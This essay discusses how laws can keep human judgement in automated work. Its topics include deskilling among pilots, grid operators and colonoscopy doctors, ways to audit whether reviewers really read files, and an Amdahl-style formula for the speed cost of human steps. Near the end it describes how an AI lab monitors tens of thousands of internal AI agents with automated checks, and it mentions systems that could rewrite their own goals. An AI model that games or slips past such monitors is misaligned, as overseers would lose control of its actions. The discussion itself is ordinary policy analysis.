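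There are good reasons to require presence. A crew member in a van cannot pull the train's emergency brake and may be miles away when the engineer collapses. An inspector can also verify presence by boarding the train or reading the crew list, but there is no such record of whether the conductor was watching the signals or her phone. The Federal Railroad Administration requires specially approved one-person operations to report each year how often crew members lost their certification for breaking operating rules. This comes closer to measuring how people work, but it includes only the lapses that someone notices.

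The same difficulty would have affected California's bills. A safety operator can be present in a truck for eight hours and still be unable to take over in the two seconds when it is necessary, a problem also seen in airline pilots using autopilot. A patrol officer who stopped the truck would let it go because there was a person in it.

Minimum staffing rules could help where rules requiring human approval fail. A legislature could require a benefits agency to employ enough reviewers to give each decision five minutes, and an auditor could check compliance against the payroll. The reviewers might still approve everything without reading it, but the agency would already be paying for their time, so it would save no money by hurrying them.

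## Keeping people able to take over

A law can require a truck to carry a safety operator and give her the right to take the wheel, but she must also be able to drive it. Likewise, an official's right to overrule benefits software, or a minister's right to switch it off, is of little use if nobody in the organisation can still do the work. The software itself may erode that ability through deskilling, the loss of a human skill because a machine now does the work that kept people in practice.

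*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about control rooms in industrial plants, explained how automation can leave operators less able to take over. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can, and operators are left with the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. They watch the machine and take over when it fails. A failure usually means that something unusual is going on, so the operator needs more skill than usual but has had less practice.

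An operator who takes over suddenly from a machine has to act without a feel for what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel. Watching the machine is a poor substitute for this preparation, because even motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Alarms can alert operators to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarms stop working.

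Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. Her paper is mostly an argument from earlier studies. More direct evidence has since come from pilots, grid operators and doctors, but it is mixed.

### Flying without the computer

On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447, an Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, and two co-pilots had to fly by hand at cruising altitude with unreliable speed readings. Holding the nose and the engine thrust steady would probably have kept the aircraft safe. Instead, the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the wings stalled and lost much of their lift. The crew never recognised the stall, and the aircraft hit the Atlantic a little over four minutes after the autopilot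 disconnected. All 228 people aboard died.

French investigators found that the co-pilots had not trained in manual handling at high altitude. The co-pilots may never have had this skill, so the accident is weak evidence that automation eroded it. The stall warning was also confusing, because it stopped when the measured speed became very low and sounded again when the nose came down. Other crews had lost their speed readings in similar conditions and flown on safely.

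Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. Their ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact, although only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the display that shows which way to steer switched off.

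The pilots did much worse at keeping track of the flight. When the researchers took away the computer that follows the route, the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons, a skill they had all learned but no longer practised. Only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from the runway without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum altitude printed on their chart.

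Casner and colleagues then disabled the warning system without telling the pilots and introduced instrument failures, including a blockage of the speed sensors. All 16 pilots said that something was wrong. Fifteen still followed the false reading until the stall warning went off, and for eight of them it went off at least four times. Pilots who practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training did no better than the rest.

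The researchers also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the route computer on, compared with 5% with it off. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. Casner and colleagues suspect that these pilots lost the skill because they had stopped following the flight when the computer was flying it. But nobody had tested the same pilots years earlier, so the study cannot show how much skill any of them had lost. Carelessness might also explain both the mind-wandering and the poor navigation.

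The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has mostly responded with advice. It issued a safety alert, *SAFO 17007* (2017), based on the recommendations of a committee on airline training. Werfelman (2017) reports that, under the alert, airlines' policies should encourage pilots to fly manually and crews should judge when it is safe to do so. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) adds recommended practices for manual flying and for monitoring automated systems. Neither document requires airlines to schedule manual flying. The FAA has since drawn up a *SAFO Survey for Training* to find out how operators responded to the alert.

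The binding rules cover simulator training. Since 2019, American airline pilots have had to practise flying by hand with unreliable speed readings and recovering from a full stall, skills that the crew of flight 447 lacked.

### Closing the breakers by hand

On 23 December 2015, hackers took over the control computers of three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine and opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations. Around 225,000 customers lost power. The attackers also wiped computers and damaged the devices that connected the control rooms to the substations, so operators could not close the breakers remotely. Staff drove to the substations and closed them by hand, and power was back within about six hours. The companies ran parts of their networks manually for some time afterwards.

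The Ukrainian distributors could restore power by hand because the breakers still had manual controls and enough people nearby knew how to use them. A company that had cut its field crews to save money would have had the same legal authority over its network but a much longer blackout. This is a single case with no comparison, but it is hard to doubt that the crews sped up the recovery.

During the 2003 blackout in North America, alarm software at an Ohio utility failed without any sign, and for more than an hour the operators did not know that their network was in trouble and that they needed to act. Bainbridge had asked twenty years earlier who would notice such a failure. Investigators later concluded that cutting off some customers around Cleveland in time would probably have stopped the blackout, which spread to about 50 million people.

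Standards for the high-voltage network became mandatory in the United States after the blackout. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes them, requires control-room operators to be certified by examination. Companies must train operators for their particular tasks and check that they can do them. Companies that control the most critical lines must also use simulators for emergency training. Operators must be able to protect the network, including by cutting off customers, without waiting for a manager's approval.

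Of the rules discussed so far, these come closest to requiring that people with authority also have the ability to use it. But they mostly do not cover local distribution, which is what the three Ukrainian companies did. Another limitation is that the examination tests what an operator knows about the network, so someone could pass it without ever having worked with screens that showed wrong information.

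### Colonoscopy on the days without AI

Doctors who perform colonoscopies look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI can now mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres were in a trial in which the AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with those from AI-free days in the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies with the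 new system in place. The same 19 doctors, with an average of almost 28 years' experience, did all the examinations.

The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). With AI, it was 25.3% in the later period. A hospital that compared only the two later rates would have concluded that the software raised detection by about three percentage points, although both rates were lower than before the software was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit reported in randomised trials of these systems may likewise come from doctors performing worse without AI than they used to.

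The fall has other possible explanations. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for other patients, and the centres then performed almost twice as many of the examinations studied as before. Hurried doctors might find less, and the researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent looking. The mix of patients also changed, although the fall remained after adjusting for age and sex. The fall was largest in the two centres that had started with the highest rates, as would be expected if those rates had been unusually high by chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

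Later studies have not found the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before AI, with AI and after its removal. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a rougher measure that needs no laboratory result.

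| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only significant change was that the less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI. After they lost it, their rate, adjusted for the patients they saw, did not differ significantly from their rate before they had it.

Pedersen and colleagues note that when researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Deskilling might therefore be a habit of relying on AI that fades once doctors stop using it.

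A Japanese study fits this explanation poorly. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations at a hospital with AI in half of its rooms, so its doctors also worked with and without it during the same period. Over three years, their detection rate without AI did not decline, and the doctors who had been good at finding adenomas improved further. Pedersen and colleagues object that doctors may learn a good deal in three years whatever tools they use, which could hide a loss of skill.

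*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. That study is a good reason to worry and to measure doctors' unaided performance wherever hospitals introduce such systems, but it is not enough to establish that AI makes experienced doctors worse.

### The price of staying in practice

Bainbridge's first suggestion was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. In the benefits agency, each official could spend one working day in twenty assessing claims without seeing the software's result. If a full assessment takes 40 minutes, she would complete 12 claims that day. She could then compare her decisions with the software's, and a colleague could settle the differences. This would give her feedback, which Bainbridge thought necessary for developing this kind of knowledge,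 and show the agency how accurate its staff are on their own.

Nobody knows how much manual work is enough to preserve skill. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their later examinations without AI, so if their skill really declined, working manually one day in twenty looks far too little. If it didn't decline, the study is no evidence that they needed to do so many examinations unaided. Casner and colleagues recommend more manual flying, but the pilots in their study who had recently practised it did not handle the aircraft measurably better. With only 16 pilots, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

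Simulator drills let people practise failures that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. They take working time and sometimes expensive equipment, although an agency that processes claims could use old claims with errors planted in them. Bainbridge thought that a primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that people needed a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. The pilots who had rehearsed instrument failures did no better in the simulator, perhaps because airlines rehearse a few familiar ones, which suggests that the choice of what to practise matters. Nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies. One such strategy is to check one instrument against another, which about a third of the pilots failed to do when their altimeter was wrong.

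Skilled staff can take over only if there are enough of them. At 40 minutes per claim, an agency that had cut its staff to seven reviewers could assess by hand only 84 of its 10,000 daily claims. Assessing them all would take 833 officials, and keeping that many in reserve would defeat the purpose of buying the software. A legislature that wants a workable minimum therefore has to decide which claims cannot wait. If those are the 5% from people with no other income, 42 officials could handle them. The American policy on agencies' critical functions calls for enough trained staff to carry on if a contractor defaults, but doesn't specify how many. The Ukrainian recovery is the best evidence for minimum staffing, and I know of no experiment that tests it.

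Unaided certification would require people to prove from time to time that they can work without the machine. A fair test needs many cases. Over 100 colonoscopies, a doctor whose true detection rate is 28% could by chance score anywhere between about 19% and 37%, so a fall of six points, as in Poland, would be hard to distinguish from chance. Over 1,000 examinations the range narrows to between 25% and 31%, but some doctors would take years to do that many. Testing doctors on recorded examinations with known polyps would be faster, although spotting a polyp on a recording is only part of the job. Certification would also mainly identify people who have already lost a skill, and they would then need time to practise.

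An exercise with the system switched off tests the whole organisation. An agency might begin with one office on a quiet day, then try a whole region for a week, and finally hold an exercise without notice. The agency would find out whether anyone could still open the payroll records without the software and who had the authority to prioritise urgent claims. The Norwegian study was in effect a long exercise of this kind, and the doctors kept up their detection rates. But such exercises can also harm the people an organisation serves. Budzyń and colleagues cite pooled trials in which AI raised the detection rate by about eight percentage points. If that is right, a hospital that did 100 colonoscopies without AI could miss adenomas in about eight patients that it would have found with the software. Hospitals may have good reason to hold such exercises rarely, and to tell patients about them.

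These costs are hardest to defend when the software works well, because managers will see people rehearsing for a failure that hasn't happened in years. But when failures are rare, people get little practice from handling real ones, and Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

### Skills that nobody has learned

All of these remedies maintain skills that people have already learned. Even the Norwegian doctors whom the researchers called inexperienced had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began, and Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold if airlines cut back on basic manual training. Neither study provides much evidence about people who work with AI from their first day.

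Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving AI to trainees and early-career doctors first, because they gain most from it. This makes sense for today's patients. But those doctors are still learning to find polyps themselves, and in twenty years they will be the experienced doctors a hospital relies on when the system fails. One compromise is to have trainees reach a set standard without AI before they use it, and to accept that they will miss more polyps in the meantime. An experienced doctor could check their work, but this would take up her time.

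Some tasks have no manual version to practise. French family-benefits software scores 13.8 million households, which inspectors never did by hand. If a court ordered the fund to stop using the software, inspectors could not take over the scoring, but they could go back to cruder methods such as random checks and tips from other agencies. For such tasks, the power to withdraw a system depends on keeping a simpler method available. Bainbridge thought that failures that develop within seconds require a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build the plant if they could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

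However, people have always given up skills, often rightly. Hardly anyone can use logarithm tables any more, and nobody is worse off. The pilots in the simulator had trouble with radio beacons, but an airliner usually has more than one navigation computer, and training with beacons takes time away from practising for a stall. An old method can still be worth relearning if it fails for different reasons from the new technology. In 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed teaching its students to navigate by the stars, partly because an enemy can interfere with satellite signals.

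It is too early to let doctors lose the ability to find polyps during colonoscopy without AI. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of AI tools for detecting the disease, many of the extra growths the software finds are very small adenomas, and no randomised trial has yet shown that it reduces cancer cases or deaths.

For reserved functions, it also matters which skill is lost. A magistrate can safely forget how to search a printed index of case law, because software does that and she can check what it finds. But if she forgets how to weigh conflicting testimony, she can no longer tell whether the software's draft judgment is right, and she needs to be able to tell each time she signs one, even if the system never breaks down.

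## Enforcement and competitiveness across the cases

For each rule, the table shows what is reserved, for whom, how anyone would notice a breach, and what is given up by following the rule.

| Rule | What it reserves | To whom | How a breach would show | Cost of keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EESC opinion, 2017 | Control of machines in general | "People", unspecified | No mechanism | Not estimated |
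| AI Act, Article 14 | No function, only the power to override or stop | Staff the deployer assigns | Inspection of design and staffing | Design, training, staff time |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Very little, since it mostly bans practices | Nobody in particular | Finding the software in use | Whatever the banned uses were worth |
| SNAP food aid | Interviews and eligibility decisions | State civil servants | Reports by the states themselves | Salaries |
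| US inherently governmental work | Binding use of federal authority | Federal employees | The agency's own review | Staff where a contractor might be cheaper |
| France | The answer to an appeal | An official | A missing notice, if the recipient spots it | Staff for contested cases |
| Germany, section 35a | Decisions involving discretion | Officials | Reasons that a court can read | An official's time on each such case |
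| Italy, Article 15 | Judicial decisions | Magistrates | An ordinary appeal | Magistrates' time |
| Nuclear pledges | The launch decision | Leaders and crews | No outside check | Little for states that could survive a first strike |
| Albanian court's principles | All public powers | The office-holder | A lawsuit, if anyone has standing | Staff able to assess bids |
| US two-person trains | A place on the train, with exceptions | A second crew member | The crew list | Alerters, paperwork and disputed wages |
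| California truck bills (vetoed) | A place in the vehicle | A safety operator | A roadside stop | The driver's wage |
| New Jersey petrol | Working the pump | An attendant | A look at the forecourt | A few cents a gallon |

### What an inspector can check

The crew and petrol rules are the easiest to check, but they protect the least judgement. An inspector who arrives unannounced has a fair chance of finding out whether a required employee is present or banned AI is in use, because employees appear on the payroll and software leaves contracts, licence fees and network traffic. The file contains no comparable evidence of whether a person exercised judgement.

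Bans can also be evaded. An official whose agency forbids AI can paste a claim into a chatbot on her own phone, and the agency's accounts won't show it. But an agency that wanted to break the ban for 10,000 claims a day would need a budget, a supplier and staff who knew about it, and the supplier or staff might reveal it. The agency could evade an approval rule without secrecy, just by giving officials more files than they can review.

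Vague definitions make enforcement harder. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites a typical definition of "human in the loop", under which people have input "at some level", and calls it practically meaningless. A single click satisfies that definition, so an enforceable rule would have to specify what evidence of human judgement an organisation must keep.

### Records that could show judgement

Timing is the easiest evidence to collect. The benefits agency's software could log when an official opened a file, which documents she looked at and when she signed. Such a log is better evidence that a review was too short than that the official reviewed the file properly. She cannot compare two documents in 20 seconds, but she can leave a file open without reading it, and a manager can tell staff to click on every document before signing.

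Override rates are ambiguous on their own, but they become more useful if the agency assigns files at random and compares its officials. If most officials override 2% of recommendations and one overrides none in 2,000 files, she is probably not reading the files. The comparison fails if all the officials approve recommendations without reading, and an official who knows about it can avoid detection by overriding the recommendation in every fiftieth file, regardless of its contents.

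Tests that use planted errors are harder to fake. Airport security software already inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans and records whether the screener notices. In the agency, an outside auditor could add one false file a day to each reviewer's queue, modelled on mistakes that claimants had exposed on appeal. With 104 reviewers spending five minutes a file, this would take under nine hours a day, or about one additional reviewer. If a team caught 24 of 30 planted errors, its true rate would probably lie between about 63% and 90%, well above that of a team that caught a third. The agency could still cheat by planting only obvious errors, so it should not choose them itself. Staff who learned to recognize the false files could also read those and skip the rest.

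Planted errors also require a case with a right answer, and discretionary decisions, such as whether to spare a family a repayment, often have none. For these, an auditor could show a closed case to 100 officials, telling half that the software recommends a waiver and half that it recommends against one. If 45 of the first 50 grant the waiver and only 10 of the others do, the recommendation determines most of the decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists a condition called tracking, which requires the system's behaviour to respond to the human's reasons, and this experiment would show when that condition fails. However, officials who know they are in an experiment will read more carefully, and judges might object that an auditor who scores their decisions threatens their independence.

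An organisation can defeat any one of these checks fairly cheaply. To defeat all of them, it would have to pay for the reviewers' time and have them find real mistakes, so it would save very little by only pretending to review.

### Who could complain

Records help only if someone is allowed to see them and has a reason to act on them. Claimants have a reason to act but can see only their own files. Regulators under the AI Act will be able to demand documents and impose fines, but the Omnibus has delayed the oversight duties until December 2027 at the earliest. In the United States, an agency that wants to contract out work largely polices its own compliance with the rules on inherently governmental work. No court or inspector can examine a nuclear command system.

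The conductors' union supports the rail rule, and a union of benefits assessors could defend a staffing rule in the same way. The assessors' union would be less dependable in protecting the quality of review, since it would have to report its own members for careless reading. Organisations like those challenging the French family-benefits scores don't have this conflict of interest, but they would need a legal right to statistics from many files.

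Punishing the official who signed a refusal would put her back in the moral crumple zone. A rule that voided refusals whenever the agency had allowed too little time to review them would instead put the burden on whoever set the workload. It would also benefit claimants, whereas a fine goes to the treasury.

### A ceiling on speed

The cost of reserving a step depends on how fast everything around it becomes. Suppose an official takes 40 minutes to assess a claim, and a law reserves four of those minutes for her, in which she reads the key documents and decides. Call the reserved share of the work *h*, here 0.1. AI then does the remaining share, 1 − *h*, *k* times faster. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, it now takes *h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*, so the gain in speed is

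1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*).

When *k* is 10, the other 36 minutes shrink to 3.6, the claim takes 7.6 minutes, and the gain is 5.3. When *k* is 50, the claim takes 4.7 minutes and the gain is 8.5. The claim can't take less than four minutes however good the software becomes, so the gain always stays below 1/*h*, which is 10.

| Speed-up of the automated part | Nothing reserved | Four minutes reserved | A 20-second signature |
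|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 10 | 5.3 | 9.3 |
| 50 times | 50 | 8.5 | 35.5 |

Gene Amdahl made this argument about computers in 1967, and *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to AI agents. According to the paper, the novel part of a task stays slow because it needs human thought.

The last column shows why enforcement gets harder as AI improves. An agency that replaces real review with a signature works less than twice as fast when *k* is 10 but about four times as fast when *k* is 50. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which is about policing, argues more broadly that general-purpose AI can deliver the promised automation only to the extent that human oversight relaxes, because proper oversight uses the time and expertise that automation was supposed to free. This is too strong if it means that review cancels the whole benefit,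 since doing four minutes of real work instead of forty still saves 90% of the time.

### Where the formula misleads

The formula's ratio is the wrong measure for some organisations. The reserved step never takes the agency more than four minutes a claim. For 10,000 claims a day, that is at most 667 hours, or about 83 officials, compared with the 833 it would need without software. A rival that reserved nothing for humans would be far faster, but a benefits agency has no rivals and a roughly fixed number of claims. The ratio matters more to a firm that competes on price or delivery time.

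It also assumes that the steps happen one after another. If the official can interview the claimant while the software matches payroll records, the claim takes as long as the slower of the two. With the same numbers, the gain is already 10 when *k* is 10. An agency can also hire more officials to work on different claims at once, which shortens the queue but doesn't make any claim cheaper to process.

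*The Novelty Bottleneck* contrasts Amdahl's law with Gustafson's, which holds that people can use faster machines to do more in the same time instead of finishing a fixed job sooner. A scientist who spends an hour choosing a question might have agents run fifty experiments on it instead of one. This avoids the ceiling only if the extra work needs no extra human attention. It would not help the agency, because each new claim needs another four minutes of human attention.

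Some of the most important decisions make up a tiny share of the work. If a person's decision is a thousandth of the labour in a large project (*h* = 0.001), speeding up the rest 50 times (*k* = 50) still makes the whole project about 48 times faster. Launch orders and votes in parliament fit this description if only the act of deciding is counted. But the person also has to learn enough to decide well, and if that preparation is part of the reserved step, *h* may be many times larger. A government that wants both speed and a reserved decision therefore has an incentive to define the decision narrowly.

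Finally, people may pay for a human decision. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that responsible practices spread because they attract staff and sometimes customers. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. Amodei has an interest in making this argument, though he accepts that competition also discourages responsible practices. Buyers also need a way to check what they are paying for. A bank whose staff really read loan applications can charge for this only if customers can distinguish it from a bank whose staff just sign them. Publishing how often staff catch errors planted in the applications would help customers do so.

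### The Draghi report and its critics

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on European competitiveness that the Commission had requested. He attributed most of the gap in income per head between the EU and the United States to lower productivity, and much of that to Europe's weakness in digital technology. He criticised the EU for regulating technology before harm occurs, citing as one example the AI Act's additional duties for the largest general-purpose models. He did not target human oversight, but a year later he called for a pause in the Act's high-risk stage, which includes Article 14, until its drawbacks were better understood. The Omnibus has since delayed that stage.

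In November 2025, more than 120 civil society groups and trade unions opposed the Omnibus plans, calling them a historic rollback of digital rights. The legal scholar Anu Bradford argued in 2024 that the choice between regulation and innovation is false. She attributed Europe's lag to a fragmented market, shallow capital markets, harsh insolvency laws and difficulty attracting talent. Draghi's report also emphasizes the first two, so the disagreement is partly about how much regulation adds to them.

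The formula suggests that both sides could be right at different times. If AI only doubles the speed of a task, reserving a tenth of the task for humans reduces the possible gain by about 9%, which can hardly explain a gap between continents. If AI makes the work fifty times faster, the reduction is 83%. An exemption from oversight would therefore be worth little to a typical European firm today, but the pressure for one should grow as the tools improve.

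### Delegation inside an AI laboratory

AI companies have gone furthest in handing work over to AI quickly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports how much of the company's research and development Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from under 1% in February. To lead means to complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work without people.

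Anthropic made this measurement itself. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records of July 2026. Claude studied how staff and AI had carried them out, and separate Claude models rated the degree of automation. The index is a prototype, and a model may misjudge its own role. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because a staff survey was small and loosely worded. The new index uses work records, which should be better evidence. Even if the true share is half as large, the change took six months, and no law requires people to do a set share of such research.

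In August, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks every action before it happens, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. Another system flags some 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reach a person. If people had reviewed each of the billion decisions, taking 20 seconds each, Anthropic would have needed roughly 35,000 full-time reviewers. People cannot feasibly approve every action, so they can be in command only by deciding beforehand what agents may do and which results need approval.

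The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review, one such approval, had already become the slowest step at Anthropic. The company called this an example of Amdahl's law. A company in that position can hire more reviewers, accept the limit on its speed, or review less.

Amodei's essay proposes a legally required waiting period instead of reserving a task for humans. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to make future models more capable, and regulators could extend the wait. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day wait. If a generation of models took 180 days to develop and AI cut that to 18, a 60-day wait would bring the total back to 78, provided that development stopped during the wait. But development could continue, since staff could keep using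 the previous model. The wait also would not require people to do the research, although Amodei hopes it would let them stay involved.

A rule that sets a date is at least easier to check than one that depends on judgement. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that since mid-October six METR researchers have had much the same access to new models as employees. They might be able to tell whether staff used a model too early, but a company could still describe capabilities work as safety research.

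### Talks between Washington and Beijing

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that slowing down brought a real competitive disadvantage. A country faces the same problem if it reserves functions for people and its rivals don't. If it keeps people in a tenth of the work and a rival keeps nobody, the rival is 1.9 times as fast when *k*, the speed of AI relative to people, is 10, and 5.9 times as fast when *k* is 50. Because this gap widens as AI gets faster, an agreement to keep people involved becomes harder to sustain the longer governments wait.

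At a September 2026 summit in Washington, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Before the next summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" (quoted in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

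At that summit, in Shenzhen in November, Xi said that AI should always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent then announced a more specific understanding, saying in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) both that people should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes and that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions". If a military launched a thousand air strikes in a day, the first wording would require human involvement in each strike, while the second might require it only in the order to begin them.

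VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions the understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Checking it would be at least as hard as checking a nuclear pledge, and the armed forces would give up more military advantage by keeping it than by keeping a nuclear pledge, because speed helps win conventional battles.

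There is no agreement on the pace of AI development. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". Gao would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, objected that powerful people with vested interests should not set the pace. His suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown designed by the leading companies could protect their lead. But he supported mandatory incident reporting and wanted the two governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident.

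The status of the dialogue was still unclear after the Shenzhen summit. The two governments have agreed mainly on warnings and on military principles that each can interpret for itself. Nothing they have announced would stop either from automating its tax offices or courts to get ahead of the other.

### Few functions strictly or many loosely

A legislature with a limited enforcement budget could reserve only a handful of functions, so that it can afford planted errors, regular unaided practice and enough staff for each. This approach can also be faster. Suppose officials fully assess the 5% of claims from people with no other income and leave the rest to software. Under the formula, with *k* at 50, the agency works 14.5 times as fast as before, compared with 8.5 times if an official spends four minutes on every claim. The most vulnerable claimants also get a full human assessment instead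 of a short one.

The other 95% get no human review unless they appeal, and some will not know how. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that people approve individual decisions above a certain value or for vulnerable groups, monitor exceptions among the rest, and review overall results. This resembles strict rules for a few functions and loose ones for many. It can work if the law defines who counts as vulnerable, because software that selects the cases for human review can leave out its own mistakes.

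Supporters of many loose rules can answer that nobody knows which functions will matter most in twenty years. A light requirement keeps some people in each field who know the work, so a legislature could tighten the rule later, whereas Michigan found a fully automated system very hard to undo. If people lose influence through thousands of small replacements, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, protecting only judges and launch officers would prevent little of the loss.

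That is a serious objection to relying on a few reserved functions alone, but loose rules tend to decay without anyone deciding that they should, as the software company's code review did. They can also do harm as they decay, because a reviewer in name only reassures the public and takes the blame. A looser rule seems worth having if it requires something an auditor can count, such as staff who regularly do the work unaided, but much less so if it requires only a signature. Even auditable rules cost money every year, and Kulveit and colleagues regard such limits as stopgaps, so a legislature might prefer to spend the money on the few functions through which people can still change all the other rules, such as lawmaking and the courts.
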